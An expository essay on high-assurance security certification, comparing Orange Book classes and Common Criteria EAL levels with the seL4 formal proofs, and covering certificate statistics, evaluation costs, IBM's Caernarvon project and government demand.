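The Orange Book's designers also had to decide how far proofs should extend toward the compiled code. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a 1979 proposal for a series of levels by G. H. Nibaldi of the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor. The fourth level required a proof that a detailed specification correctly implemented a security model, the fifth extended the proof to the source code, and the sixth extended the analysis to the compiled code.

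Experience soon made the upper two levels look unrealistic. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify the low-level code of a security kernel, the small core of an operating system that enforces its access rules. They completed only 35 to 40 percent of it. Another group verified the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, and its work suggested that a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take one person about 670 to 2,000 working days, and the kernels the government wanted were considerably larger.

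Class A1 required proof of the design only. Developers had to use an approved verification program to show that the system's specification was consistent with the security model. The authorities expected to add a class A2 with proofs of code, but never did. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes an example of work toward A1, a kernel that let several isolated virtual computers share one machine. Its developers at Digital Equipment Corporation wrote the formal specification in a language called Ina Jo and proved properties of the specification, not of the code.

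Researchers disagreed sharply about whether proving a design correct was worth doing. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, wrote in 1985 that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until somebody has shown that the running program implements it. They objected most to projects in which separate teams wrote the code and the specification independently, and called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof".

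Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended proofs of design. He argued that by the time anyone finished proving a whole system, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead. He also argued that proofs of code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design.

Neumann seems right about where to begin. The covert channel in the link above, for example, is a design flaw that no proof of the code would remove. But his argument doesn't answer Boyer and Moore's complaint, because a buyer who reads "verified design" on a certificate still doesn't know whether the code follows the design. EAL7 goes further than A1, since its proofs also connect the specification to the subsystems, but the same complaint applies.

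### How far the proofs about seL4 reach

The best-known proof that reaches the code is for seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core) written in about 8,700 lines of C. Researchers in Australia completed it in 2009, after years of specialist work. They used three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it does, an executable specification derived from a working prototype, and the C code itself. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, explains the framework that connects the C code to the executable specification, with Isabelle/HOL checking the proofs. The completed proof shows that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. This rules out many common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

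Researchers later proved that the abstract specification prevents programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission, provided that the system's builder sets the permissions correctly. For some processor types, they also showed that the compiled binary matches the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

| Question | EAL7 | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the specification enforce the security policy? | Proof | Proof |
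| Does the high-level design match the specification? | Proof | Proof |
| Does the source code match the design? | Mapping, code review and tests | Proof |
| Does the binary match the source code? | Controls on development tools, and tests | Proof, for some processors |
| Does the hardware behave as expected? | Tests | Assumed |
| Is the product free of timing channels? | Vulnerability analysis | Not part of the proofs |

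The seL4 proofs still assume that the hardware works as documented and that the start-up code and some short passages of hand-written assembly code are correct. An EAL7 evaluation covers more on the last two questions in the table, because evaluators examine and attack a physical product. It also covers the vendor's premises, delivery procedures and user guidance, which a proof about a kernel does not address.

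### Whether testing and code review fill the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, 2012) makes the main case against ending formal proof at the design. Many researchers had hoped that certification would create demand for program verification, but the standard does not require proof at any level that the code conforms to the specified security functions. The vendor's test cases do not have to follow from the formal model either, so a product can pass every test without anyone showing how the tests relate to what was proved. The paper also argues that the standard leaves unclear how the source code or drawings submitted as evidence relate to the finished product. Some software engineers have dismissed the whole process as testing the paperwork.

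Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card, was certified at E6, the top level of ITSEC, a forerunner of the Common Criteria. Its developers wrote the specifications in the formal notation Z and did the proofs by hand, but did not verify the code. Schmitt and Tonin later rewrote the Mondex protocol for Java Card and proved that their code met a detailed specification. The specification requires, for example, that when the card's event log is full, the program stops with an error and leaves its position in the log and the card's internal state unchanged. Beckert and colleagues show that annotations of this kind, written directly into the source code, could also serve as the design documents that the Common Criteria already require.

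Another case they describe shows that formal work is only a small part of what a high assurance level requires. The developers of a Java Card virtual machine supplied all the formal evidence for EAL7 as a series of four models, each refining the one before. The product received only EAL4+, because EAL7 also involves laborious testing and other work.

According to Beckert and colleagues, supporters of the standard reply that code verification is a separate and complementary source of assurance. At EAL7, evaluators already have access to all of the code and repeat all of the vendor's tests. Heiser (2021), one of the seL4 kernel's developers, likewise lists code inspection, rigorous testing and proof as ways to justify that an implementation follows its design in the lecture slides *Verification and seL4*.

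The reply is fairly convincing for a data diode, because evaluators can open the device and see that the high side has no light source, and a few tests cover most of what it can do. It is much less convincing for software like seL4, which can be in far more states than anybody could test. Sampling and testing could both miss a fault that appears only after a rare sequence of events. But EAL7 is feasible in practice only for products with narrow functions, where testing and inspection work best. The criticism is therefore strongest for larger software, which vendors rarely submit at that level anyway.

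Beckert and colleagues go further and suggest that verification could replace functional testing altogether. This seems too strong, since a proof about source code depends on the compiler and the hardware, and tests of the finished product can reveal faults in either. Beckert and colleagues would rather change the existing levels than add an eighth for verified code, which they fear would make industry even less willing to accept formal verification. They regard changing the levels as largely a political question. The 2022 edition requires a more complete policy model than version 3.1 did, but at EAL7 it still requires formal evidence only down to the high-level design.

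## How many products reached each level

Public lists of evaluated products go back to the first Orange Book evaluations in 1984. They record evaluations or certificates rather than products, and each has its own gaps, but the differences between levels are large enough to be clear despite most of these problems.

### Orange Book evaluations, 1984 to 1998

The American evaluation centre completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years. The totals below add up the yearly figures that Lipner gives for each class.

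| Class | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 (verified design) | 4 | 5% |

Fifteen of the 76 products were at B2 or above. The centre's staff had expected vendors to take existing products through C2, quickly add the sensitivity labels that B1 required, and meanwhile build new systems for B2 to A1. Most vendors stopped at C2 or B1.

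The table counts each evaluated version of a product separately, so it overstates how many different products reached the upper classes. By the end of 1990 the centre had completed 20 evaluations, and only three were at B2 or above: the operating systems Multics and SCOMP, and a secure network product. The other twelve evaluations at B2 or above came later, but several were of new versions of SCOMP, and two were of one system, Secure Xenix. Lipner reports no new projects aimed at B2 or above in those years. Evaluations at the lower classes increased after the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre completed 28 of its 76 evaluations in 1994 and 1995.

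Only American vendors could use the centre, so the table leaves out European evaluations under ITSEC, such as the one in which the Mondex purse reached E6.

### American products in 2006

By 2006 the Common Criteria had replaced the Orange Book in the United States. *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update* (Dale, 2006), a set of slides by the scheme's director, reports 151 validated products as of 1 August. Five were at EAL1, 70 at EAL2, 30 at EAL3, 44 at EAL4 and two at EAL5. None had reached EAL6 or EAL7.

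Vendors with products still under evaluation were not aiming much higher. Dale's chart from July 2006 shows 140 such products, with 68 at EAL2, 30 at EAL3, 12 at EAL4 and 30 at "EAL4+ and higher". That last group could include a few at EAL5 or above, but the chart does not separate them. The chart also shows 72 completed evaluations at EAL2, two more than Dale's August table, so a few products may be in the wrong row.

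Dale planned to concentrate the American scheme's shrinking budget on medium and high assurance evaluations. Nineteen years later, the scheme had no valid certificate with an assurance level.

### Certificates valid in July 2025

The Common Criteria Portal's official *Certified Products List* had 1,786 valid certificates in July 2025 and another 4,417 in its archive. In the table, "augmented" refers to certificates with a plus sign.

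| Level | Plain | Augmented | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EAL | – | – | 507 | 28% |
| EAL1 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 1% |
| EAL2 | 92 | 163 | 255 | 14% |
| EAL3 | 19 | 83 | 102 | 6% |
| EAL4 | 12 | 361 | 373 | 21% |
| EAL5 | 9 | 344 | 353 | 20% |
| EAL6 | 2 | 169 | 171 | 10% |
| EAL7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.3% |

EAL5 has nearly as many certificates as EAL4, and EAL5 to EAL7 together have 529, or 30% of the list. The steepest drop is at the last step, from 171 certificates at EAL6 to five at EAL7. Nearly nine in ten of the certificates that have a level carry a plus sign, which means that requirements were added to the standard package for that level.

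The five EAL7 certificates in the portal's table date from 2020 to 2023. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the Spanish evaluation laboratory jtsec, counts six between 2020 and 2024, including a Dutch one from 2024 that is missing from the table. jtsec collects its data from the national bodies' websites as well as the portal, which probably explains the difference.

A list of valid certificates underrepresents American ones because they expire sooner. In sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database with 6,995 records in September 2026, American certificates typically run for two years and most others for five. By jtsec's count, the American scheme issued about 15% of all certificates from 2020 to 2024 but held only 10% of the valid ones in July 2025. This has a modest effect on the overall distribution. Certificates with no EAL were about 32% of those issued in the five years, against 28% on the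 portal's list, and the shares at EAL4 to EAL7 were close to those in the table.

The same database contains two newer EAL7 certificates, both issued in France in February 2026 for software that Thales makes for smart cards. One entry in sec-certs covers version 5.1 of the software, and the other, *MultiApp V5.0 Java Card Virtual Machine*, covers version 5.0. The certificate for Arbit's data diode was due to expire in April 2026. The number of valid certificates at EAL7 has probably stayed in single digits.

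The high levels are concentrated in three countries.

| Scheme | All valid certificates | No EAL | EAL1 to EAL4 | EAL5 to EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 421 | 1 | 126 | 294 |
| Netherlands | 279 | 7 | 140 | 132 |
| Germany | 258 | 6 | 170 | 82 |
| United States | 181 | 181 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 137 | 95 | 42 | 0 |
| Canada | 135 | 104 | 31 | 0 |
| Twelve others | 375 | 113 | 241 | 21 |

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 508 (96%) of the 529 certificates at EAL5 or above. Spain issued 15 of the rest, South Korea four, and Italy and Norway one each. The American scheme certifies products against Protection Profiles without assigning a level, and Canada and Japan now do the same for most products.

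A certificate belongs to the country whose scheme issued it, not to the vendor's home country. Samsung, a Korean company, had chips certified in France in 2024, and Fortinet took its firewalls to the Dutch scheme. Vendors of the same kind of product also tend to use the same schemes, so this table does not rank countries by how careful they are.

### Smart cards and everything else

Smart cards, their chips and related devices account for 712 of the 1,786 valid certificates. The next largest categories are the catch-all "other devices" (287), office machines that print, scan and copy (252) and network equipment (238). The portal publishes tables by category and by level, but none that combines the two.

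Each entry on the June 2024 product list has a category and a level, which allows a partial comparison. The middle column below covers five complete categories: access control, firewalls and other boundary devices, data protection, databases, and intrusion detection. The last column covers the 17 newest smart-card entries, issued in April and May 2024. The 2006 American list is a useful earlier comparison because none of its 21 categories was for smart cards.

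| Level | American products, 2006 | Five categories, June 2024 | Newest smart-card entries, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EAL | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 105 | 48 | 0 |
| EAL4 | 44 | 29 | 4 |
| EAL5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| EAL6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| EAL7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 151 | 122 | 17 |

In 2006, two of the 151 American products were at EAL5 or above. In the 2024 categories, two of the 122 products were at those levels, both of them data diodes. The samples differ, since the first covers one national scheme and the second covers all of them, but there is no sign that ordinary security products moved up in those eighteen years. The main change was that by 2024 about a third of them had no level. Of the 17 smart-card products, 13 were at EAL5 or EAL6 and none was below EAL4. That sample is small and covers only two months, but it fits the longer record, in which smart-card chips and platforms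 account for almost all certifications at EAL6 and EAL7.

The high levels have also been growing. These are the certificates still valid in July 2025, by year of issue.

| Level | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 96 | 75 | 63 | 53 |
| EAL4 | 61 | 70 | 92 | 61 |
| EAL5 | 43 | 43 | 80 | 72 |
| EAL6 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 50 |
| EAL7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Certificates at EAL5 or above rose from 74 to 122 a year, while those at EAL1 to EAL3 fell from 96 to 53. The American two-year limit does not distort these counts because American certificates have no level.

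The portal's list undercounts certificates without an assurance level. It has only 70 from 2021, whereas CCLab's *2021 Common Criteria Statistics Report* gives 149, which would be about 40% of that year's certificates. jtsec describes a rising trend because its figure for 2024, 39%, is above its five-year average of 32%. Either the share dipped between 2021 and 2024 or CCLab and jtsec classify some products differently, so the recent growth in certificates without a level is less certain than it looks.

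The jtsec report counts EAL4 as "high assurance", which puts about half of all 2024 certificates in that category. Without EAL4, the share is 33%.

Smart cards and their chips usually reach EAL5 or EAL6, while most other products are at EAL4 or below, or have no level. An average across the whole list would be around EAL4, which would describe neither group well. Only a handful of data diodes and pieces of smart-card software have reached EAL7.

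Europe's new rules may change the figures. According to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a firm that evaluates and certifies products, the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EU-wide scheme, EUCC, replaces them. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report*, a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference in Rome on 29 September 2026, addressed whether EUCC has affected the number of certificates or the balance between regions.

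### Evaluations and products missing from the lists

These lists include only evaluations that ended in a certificate, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990, so it is not among the 76 Orange Book evaluations. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to another company instead of continuing to sell it. Similar cases under the Common Criteria would be missing from the lists. In July 2006, 140 American products were under evaluation, but the later lists do not show how many vendors gave up or how many first aimed for a higher level than the one they received.

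Some certificates are secret. The Dutch certification body listed three from 2024 as "withheld" on its website, with no product, vendor or level, and jtsec left them out of its totals. Products that governments evaluate for classified use may not appear on any public list. Those governments are the buyers most likely to want EAL6 or EAL7 for something other than a smart card, so public lists could undercount such products at those levels. Three withheld certificates in a year with 382 public ones do not suggest that many are secret, but there may be others that no public body has mentioned.

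Late or incomplete reporting matters less. In 2024, 26 of jtsec's 382 certificates were on national websites but not on the portal.

Counting certificates as products is a bigger problem, particularly for smart cards. Between 26 May and 1 June 2026, the French company IN Smart Identity received eleven certificates for versions and configurations of a single identity-card application, eight at EAL5+ and three at EAL4+. A company that certifies each configuration separately adds far more certificates to the upper levels than one that certifies a whole product line once. The same thing happens on a smaller scale at lower levels. Seven of the twelve database certificates on the June 2024 list were for Microsoft's SQL Server. Some products also appear under more than one category on the portal.

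There are fewer smart-card products at EAL5 and EAL6 than there are certificates at those levels, but the lists do not show how many fewer. Certificate counts also do not measure use, since a chip in millions of passports and a database with a few hundred customers each count once.

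## What high assurance costs, and what it costs to keep

A vendor that wants a certificate pays a laboratory to evaluate the product. The vendor's staff have to write the evidence, and they may have to build the product differently to make evaluation possible. The laboratory's fee is the easiest of these costs to quantify, but it is probably the smallest at the high levels.

### The laboratory's fee

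Vendors and laboratories negotiate each fee, so public figures are patchy. The main official source is *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. For it, GAO collected sample fees and durations for EAL2 to EAL4 from American laboratories. Young's lecture slides give ranges for EAL2 and EAL4. According to a column by William Jackson, Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at the company Secure Computing, cited studies of a typical evaluation. FCW's news report *GAO* (2006) includes an estimate from Daniel Kent, a director at Cisco.

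| Source | Level | Fee | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| Young | EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |
| GAO | EAL2 to EAL4 | Up to $350,000 | Up to 25 months |
| Jackson | Typical evaluation | $250,000 | 2 years |
| FCW | Typical evaluation | – | 10 to 18 months |
| Patel (2026) | Typical evaluation | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Months to years |

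GAO's row uses the top of each chart's scale, so the highest value in its sample may have been somewhat lower. Young's upper figure for EAL4 is more than twice GAO's, which may be because GAO's sample left out the largest products or because Young's range includes more than the laboratory's fee. Patel's estimate is twenty years newer than GAO's and about the same size, which suggests that fees have not changed much.

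The durations differ partly because vendors and laboratories measure different periods. GAO found that vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate to the day they receive it. Laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing.

Fees for EAL5 and above are harder to find. In 2006, under the American scheme, the National Security Agency itself did any testing beyond what EAL4 required, so commercial laboratories in the United States had no price for it.

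A few hundred thousand dollars is not much for a large company, but many vendors tried evaluation and didn't come back. Smith studied 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005 and found that only 30 percent of vendors had had more than one product evaluated. Even after he allowed for mergers and bankruptcies, 49 percent appeared to have dropped out since 2002. These numbers don't show that the fee was the reason. According to Jackson, many vendors seemed to feel that their return was inadequate, which depends as much on sales as on cost.

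### The vendor's evidence

Before a laboratory can start an evaluation, the vendor has to give it documents to check. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write them. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Vendors that kept their documents up to date could expect the next evaluation to be faster and cheaper.

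Patel describes the mistakes vendors make when writing evaluation documents. They often assemble the functional specification from datasheets, which describe what the product is for, not what each interface does, so the laboratory sends it back, sometimes repeatedly. Vendors also copy an old Security Target forward, including claims that the new version doesn't meet. Others include a third-party library that they only bundle with the product inside the evaluation boundary, and then have to produce design evidence that nobody at the company has. Moving the boundary late is among the most expensive corrections because it means redoing all the work based on it.

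Higher assurance levels require more evidence and more engineering to support it. According to Jackson, aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 can double a product's development time.

### Building a product that evaluators can examine

Better documents can't solve every problem. Patel gives the example of the random numbers a device uses to make its encryption keys. They come from a physical source of noise, often inside a chip that the vendor licenses from another company. American Protection Profiles require the vendor to explain where the randomness comes from and to supply a large amount of raw output. The chip's supplier may refuse to document the source, and the finished software often has no way to export the raw data. The vendor needed to consider these requirements when it chose the chip.

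The costs are higher for a product designed around formal methods. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified networks and less classified ones. Its developers built it to meet class A1 of the Orange Book. According to the project's time records from 1987 to 1992, the formal work for A1 added about 58 percent to the cost of developing the security-critical software.

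The government paid to have the mail guard designed for A1, which was the expensive part, but the system never completed its evaluation. The developers had expected the National Security Agency to pay for the evaluation, since it was the agency's project, but the agency was not set up to do so. Military command centres used the system anyway, and Smith had heard of one still running around 2007.

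### What the seL4 proofs cost per line

The best cost figures for formal proof come from the team behind seL4, a small operating system kernel whose proof extends to its C code. Klein gives several totals in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, depending on what he counts, and compares them with a quoted cost for EAL6.

| What the figure covers | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
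|---|---|---|
| The whole project, including research, new tools and abandoned models | About 25 | About $700 |
| Proof of the kernel itself | About 12 | Under $350 |
| Estimate for the same team repeating the work with existing tools | 8 to 10 | About $230 |
| Quoted cost of an EAL6 evaluation | – | $1,000 |

Klein attributes the 25 person-years to verification. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the same research group, says the total also includes designing, documenting and writing the kernel. If so, the proof was cheaper than the $700 figure suggests. Using what it calls an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, the page estimates that a traditional EAL6 process would cost about $8.7 million for seL4's 8,700 lines.

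The rule of $1,000 per line of code may rest on very little evidence. Ganssle, who writes about firmware, traces it to one company, Green Hills, which "apparently" spent about that much per line to reach EAL6+.

Klein admits the comparison is not entirely fair. The seL4 proof concerns whether the kernel works correctly in general, whereas the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties. The $350 pays only for a proof, while the $1,000 presumably also pays for tests, site controls and an attempt to break the product.

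Klein replies that proof is the most expensive of these. The Caernarvon figures below suggest otherwise, although that team had to prove much less.

Whether $350 or $700 per line is a lot depends on the alternative. Ganssle puts most firmware at $20 to $40 per line for the entire project, and concludes that formal verification costs about twenty times as much as writing the software. A blog post from the seL4 team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), compares the kernel with Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel that experienced people built at a university. It puts the full cost of seL4, excluding one-off spending on tools, at under $400 per line, only two to three times the cost of Pistachio. Both comparisons seem reasonable, because careful low-level software is expensive even without proof, and most commercial software isn't written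 that carefully.

Cost per line matters less if very few lines need a proof. Klein describes a switch that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different classifications, such as secret and top secret, and must never pass information between them. The switch needs ordinary network software, so it runs Linux, which has about a million lines of code. Each copy of Linux can reach only one of the two networks. When the user changes networks, a small program shuts that copy down, clears the network cards and starts a new one. The seL4 kernel keeps the parts separate. Apart from the kernel, the small program, about 2,000 lines of C, is the only running program that has to be trustworthy.

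At $350 a line, a proof of 2,000 lines would cost $700,000, and a proof of one copy of Linux would cost $350 million. The Linux figure is only a calculation, because Klein thought that proving systems with millions of lines correct was not feasible at the time. A vendor can choose an architecture like this one if it plans for high assurance, but it usually can't adopt one for a finished product without starting again.

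### IBM's Caernarvon project

IBM tried to reach EAL7 with a smart-card operating system, a much larger product than a data diode. *The Caernarvon Secure Embedded Operating System* (Toll, Karger and colleagues, 2007) traces the project to a request from IBM's smart-card team in Germany, who wanted much more secure cards. On the cards of the time, a running application had full control of the processor and memory, so a faulty one could overwrite another's data. Makers stored the software in read-only memory, so they could not easily correct it once customers had the cards.

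In February 2002, ATM Marketplace's *Philips Semiconductors, IBM Research to co-develop secure smart cards* reported that the two companies would build a highly secure operating system for a new Philips chip, the first smart-card chip with hardware that could keep applications apart. The system, Caernarvon, was meant to run programs from suppliers that didn't trust each other, such as a bank and an airline, on one card.

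The system had about 33,000 executable statements in C and 14,600 in assembly language, roughly five times the size of seL4. IBM's actual costs are confidential, but a crude estimate at $1,000 per line puts the cost of EAL6 alone at over $47 million.

No single organisation had all the skills or money needed to build the Caernarvon smart card operating system. Karger, McIntosh and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons Learned Building the Caernarvon High-Assurance Smart Card Operating System*, count seven partners in five countries, including Philips, the German government's information security office and two German research groups that did the formal modelling. The partners needed contracts that let them share each other's trade secrets, because the operating system's security depended on details of the chip.

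Much of the work went into things that customers would never see. The documentation came to several thousand pages, and the team wrote a program to extract part of it from comments in the source code. Because EAL7 tests must exercise all of the code, the team wrote another program to match the instructions that ran during testing to lines of source code. No suitable tools for smart-card chips were on sale, so the team spent several person-years building its own. Some EAL7 requirements were vague, and their interpretation could change when the evaluation staff changed.

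The team estimated how it had divided its spending over four years.

| Task | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Developing and documenting the operating system | 44% |
| Testing | 24% |
| Formal modelling | 10% |
| Vulnerability analysis | 9% |
| Evaluation of the software and hardware | 7% |
| Hardware documentation | 6% |

Evaluation was 7 percent of the total, so for every dollar spent on it the partners spent about thirteen on everything else. A completed EAL7 evaluation would probably have raised that share, but it would have to be several times higher to match the cost of development. Formal modelling cost less than half as much as testing. (The team modelled the security policy and did not attempt proofs of the code, as the seL4 team did.)

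The partners did finish one piece, a cryptographic library that Philips could offer to other customers. It received an EAL5+ certificate, the first at that level for such a library. Karger and colleagues recommend selling intermediate products like this because managers and funders can see that the project is producing something. They also admit that doing so slows the main project, and that later design reviews may force changes that make the early product incompatible with the final one.

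By October 2007, much of Caernarvon was running on a chip emulator, but the complete system was not on sale. Toll and colleagues described its commercial viability as "still undetermined". The 2010 account lists the library's certificate among the project's achievements, but no EAL7 certificate.

Most of the lessons Karger and colleagues draw are about money, though they never state that IBM cancelled the project or why it stopped short. High-assurance systems take longer to finish than companies are usually willing to fund them, and sponsors commonly cancel such projects just before completion, as Digital Equipment had done with its A1 system. The team had hoped to sell to governments that were planning electronic passports and employee identity cards with strong security, but those governments asked only for EAL4 or EAL5 when they bought cards. Karger and colleagues expected a cheaper,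 less secure product to win any competition that did not require a higher level.

The team still believed that a small EAL7 operating system was technically feasible, though it had not completed one to prove it. Most likely, the partners could have finished the system but had no customer who would pay the extra cost of EAL7 over EAL5.

### What happens when the product changes

The vendor pays all of this to certify one version of the product. To keep the certificate current under the CCRA's assurance continuity rules, the vendor describes every change and analyses its effect on the evidence. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. If they are major, a laboratory must re-evaluate the product, but can reuse earlier results that still hold.

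Security patches are harder to classify than changes that are clearly minor, such as rewording a menu, or clearly major, such as replacing the code that sets up encrypted tunnels. A patch may change only three lines, but those lines are often in the code that the laboratory examined most closely.

Suppose a vendor sends version 1.0 of a firewall to a laboratory on 1 January and releases a patch on the first day of every month. The evaluation takes a year and costs $250,000. When the certificate arrives, other customers are running version 1.12, but a customer who must use the certified version 1.0 has to go without a year of fixes.

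Assurance continuity works fairly well when all the patches are minor. If the vendor reports its changes every three months and the certification body takes a month to approve them, the newest certified version is between one and four months old.

If each year brings one major change, the vendor has to keep going back to the laboratory. It sends in version 1.12 on the day it receives the certificate for 1.0, and gets the next certificate a year later. Without maintenance in between, the newest certified version is always between one and two years old, and the vendor pays up to $250,000 a year for it. (Re-evaluation should cost less than a first evaluation, since the laboratory can reuse results.)

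Fully evaluating every monthly release would cost a vendor 12 × $250,000, or $3 million a year. Twelve evaluations would be in progress at once, and each certificate would arrive a year after the release it covers.

Updating the product during the evaluation doesn't solve the problem either. Patel reports that a new build can invalidate weeks of recorded test evidence. If each monthly patch invalidated two weeks of work, the laboratory would lose nearly half of every month, and the one-year evaluation would take almost two years.

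Of the 18 federal agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the products on the list were not the most current versions. Kent warned in 2006 that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) describes buyers who often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one.

As one remedy, GAO suggested that vendors enter evaluation before they release the product, and found one that had done so. But Audrey Dale, the director of the American scheme, told Route Fifty that her office did not want to evaluate products still in development. She called the length of evaluations "a huge problem", and cited as progress the rule that only the changes in a later release needed evaluating.

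At the high levels, each change to the product affects more evidence. Someone has to update the formal model, the semiformal design and the mapping from design to code, and at EAL7 the laboratory has to repeat all of the vendor's tests. The proofs also have to be maintained. Trustworthy Systems reports that the proof files for seL4 grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 because the team added features and proved more properties.

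These costs favour products that seldom change. The maker of a chip or a data diode can spread the price of a certificate over years of sales of the same design, which isn't possible for an operating system with monthly patches.

### How far AI-written proofs would lower the cost

AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could do most to lower the cost of work like seL4's. The 2009 seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. According to Klein, it was too long for any one person on the team to keep entirely in mind, but nobody had to, because the Isabelle program checks every step. Whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, a certification body would need to examine only the specification, the properties that the team proved about it, and the mathematical model of the C language. Isabelle rejects incorrect proofs, so an AI system's unreliability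 matters less here than in most other work.

Choosing what to prove is harder to delegate to an AI system. The seL4 team found 144 bugs in the C code during the proof. When a proof fails, somebody has to work out whether the code, the specification or the proof is wrong. An AI system could write a specification that is easy to satisfy but omits what the buyer cares about, and the checker would still accept a proof that the code meets it.

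A vendor that wanted EAL7 would save less than the seL4 figures suggest. Formal modelling accounted for only 10 percent of the Caernarvon partners' costs. Under the standard, a proof of the code also does not replace testing, so a vendor with a proof would still have to run the tests and map the design to the code.

Larger savings would have to come from development, documentation and testing, which together made up 68 percent of Caernarvon's costs. AI systems might help with those too, but the work differs from writing proofs, and documents and tests have no checker like Isabelle. The Caernarvon team looked into generating tests automatically from a model of the file system. The results were disappointing because the card's flash memory had far more internal states than the model described, so people had to write the tests by hand.

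Cheaper proofs would make it somewhat easier to build a product that evaluators can examine. At $350 a line, $700,000 pays for proofs of 2,000 lines. At a hypothetical $20 a line, it would pay for 35,000, and designers would have less need to fit all the trusted code into one tiny program.

The laboratory's fee would hardly change, because evaluators would still have to attack the finished product, repeat the tests and inspect the development sites. In the firewall example, an AI system might repair the proofs overnight after each monthly patch, but in a year with a major change the newest certified version would still be one to two years old. To shorten that delay, certification bodies would have to accept a rechecked proof as evidence that a security patch is a minor change.

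## What buyers required and which certificates governments recognised

The governments that the Caernarvon partners hoped to sell to asked for cards at EAL4 or EAL5, so a finished EAL7 card would have offered them little more than a cheaper one. Demand for an assurance level depends on purchasing rules, which set what an agency must buy, and recognition agreements, which determine which foreign certificates count. A vendor can compare the sales these rules make possible with the cost of evaluation.

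### Why few customers wanted the upper Orange Book classes

The American evaluation centre expected vendors to move up from C2 to A1 because it thought customers would want mandatory access controls, meaning the labels and fixed access rules that began at class B1. Lipner recalls that the centre's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels".

The centre also assumed that businesses would value mandatory controls, but by 1990 it was clear that businesses would not use them. Companies do not sort their staff by security clearance, and civilian agencies did not think they faced the same threats as the military.

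Military users had trouble with the controls too. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describes ADEPT-50, a system that Pentagon staff used during the Vietnam War for files at several classifications. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those earlier files could read the new one. An analyst who read a top-secret report and then typed a lunch rota in the same session would have produced a top-secret rota. Files often ended up with a single permitted reader, and some became inaccessible as soon as their author closed them.

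According to Lipner, the Navy's Military Message Experiment showed that a system built on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable for secure email. Anyone who wanted to send an unclassified reply to a secret message had to take extra steps to declassify the reply. Meanwhile, computers became cheap enough for an office to give people a separate machine for each classification.

The Orange Book tied assurance to these unpopular functions, so nobody could buy a verified design without them. Comparing B3 with A1 helps isolate the demand for assurance, because the two classes have the same functions. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, but the company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than B3 would. Honeywell dropped the formal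 work and aimed for B3. This is only one company's estimate, but Honeywell had already tried to sell an A1 system.

### Digital's cancelled kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation conceived its security kernel for VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites did not start until late 1989. By then, the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Digital had left out Ethernet support to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel also let many people share one computer, at a time when offices were moving to individual workstations. American export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have made sales difficult even to close NATO allies.

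Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, although its developers thought it could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the manager responsible, says the market was too small. Digital had plans to fix the hardware and network problems, but did not expect sales to repay the cost. Some who worked on the kernel believed there were enough customers. Lipner has an interest in defending his decision, but Honeywell's sales make his view more plausible.

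Government buyers also weakened the market by publishing requests for proposals that implied strong security and then waiving the requirements. This was understandable, because evaluated systems usually cost more than ordinary ones and were older by the time they went on sale. But each waiver left vendors with fewer customers to share the cost of the next evaluation, which made the next evaluated system even more expensive.

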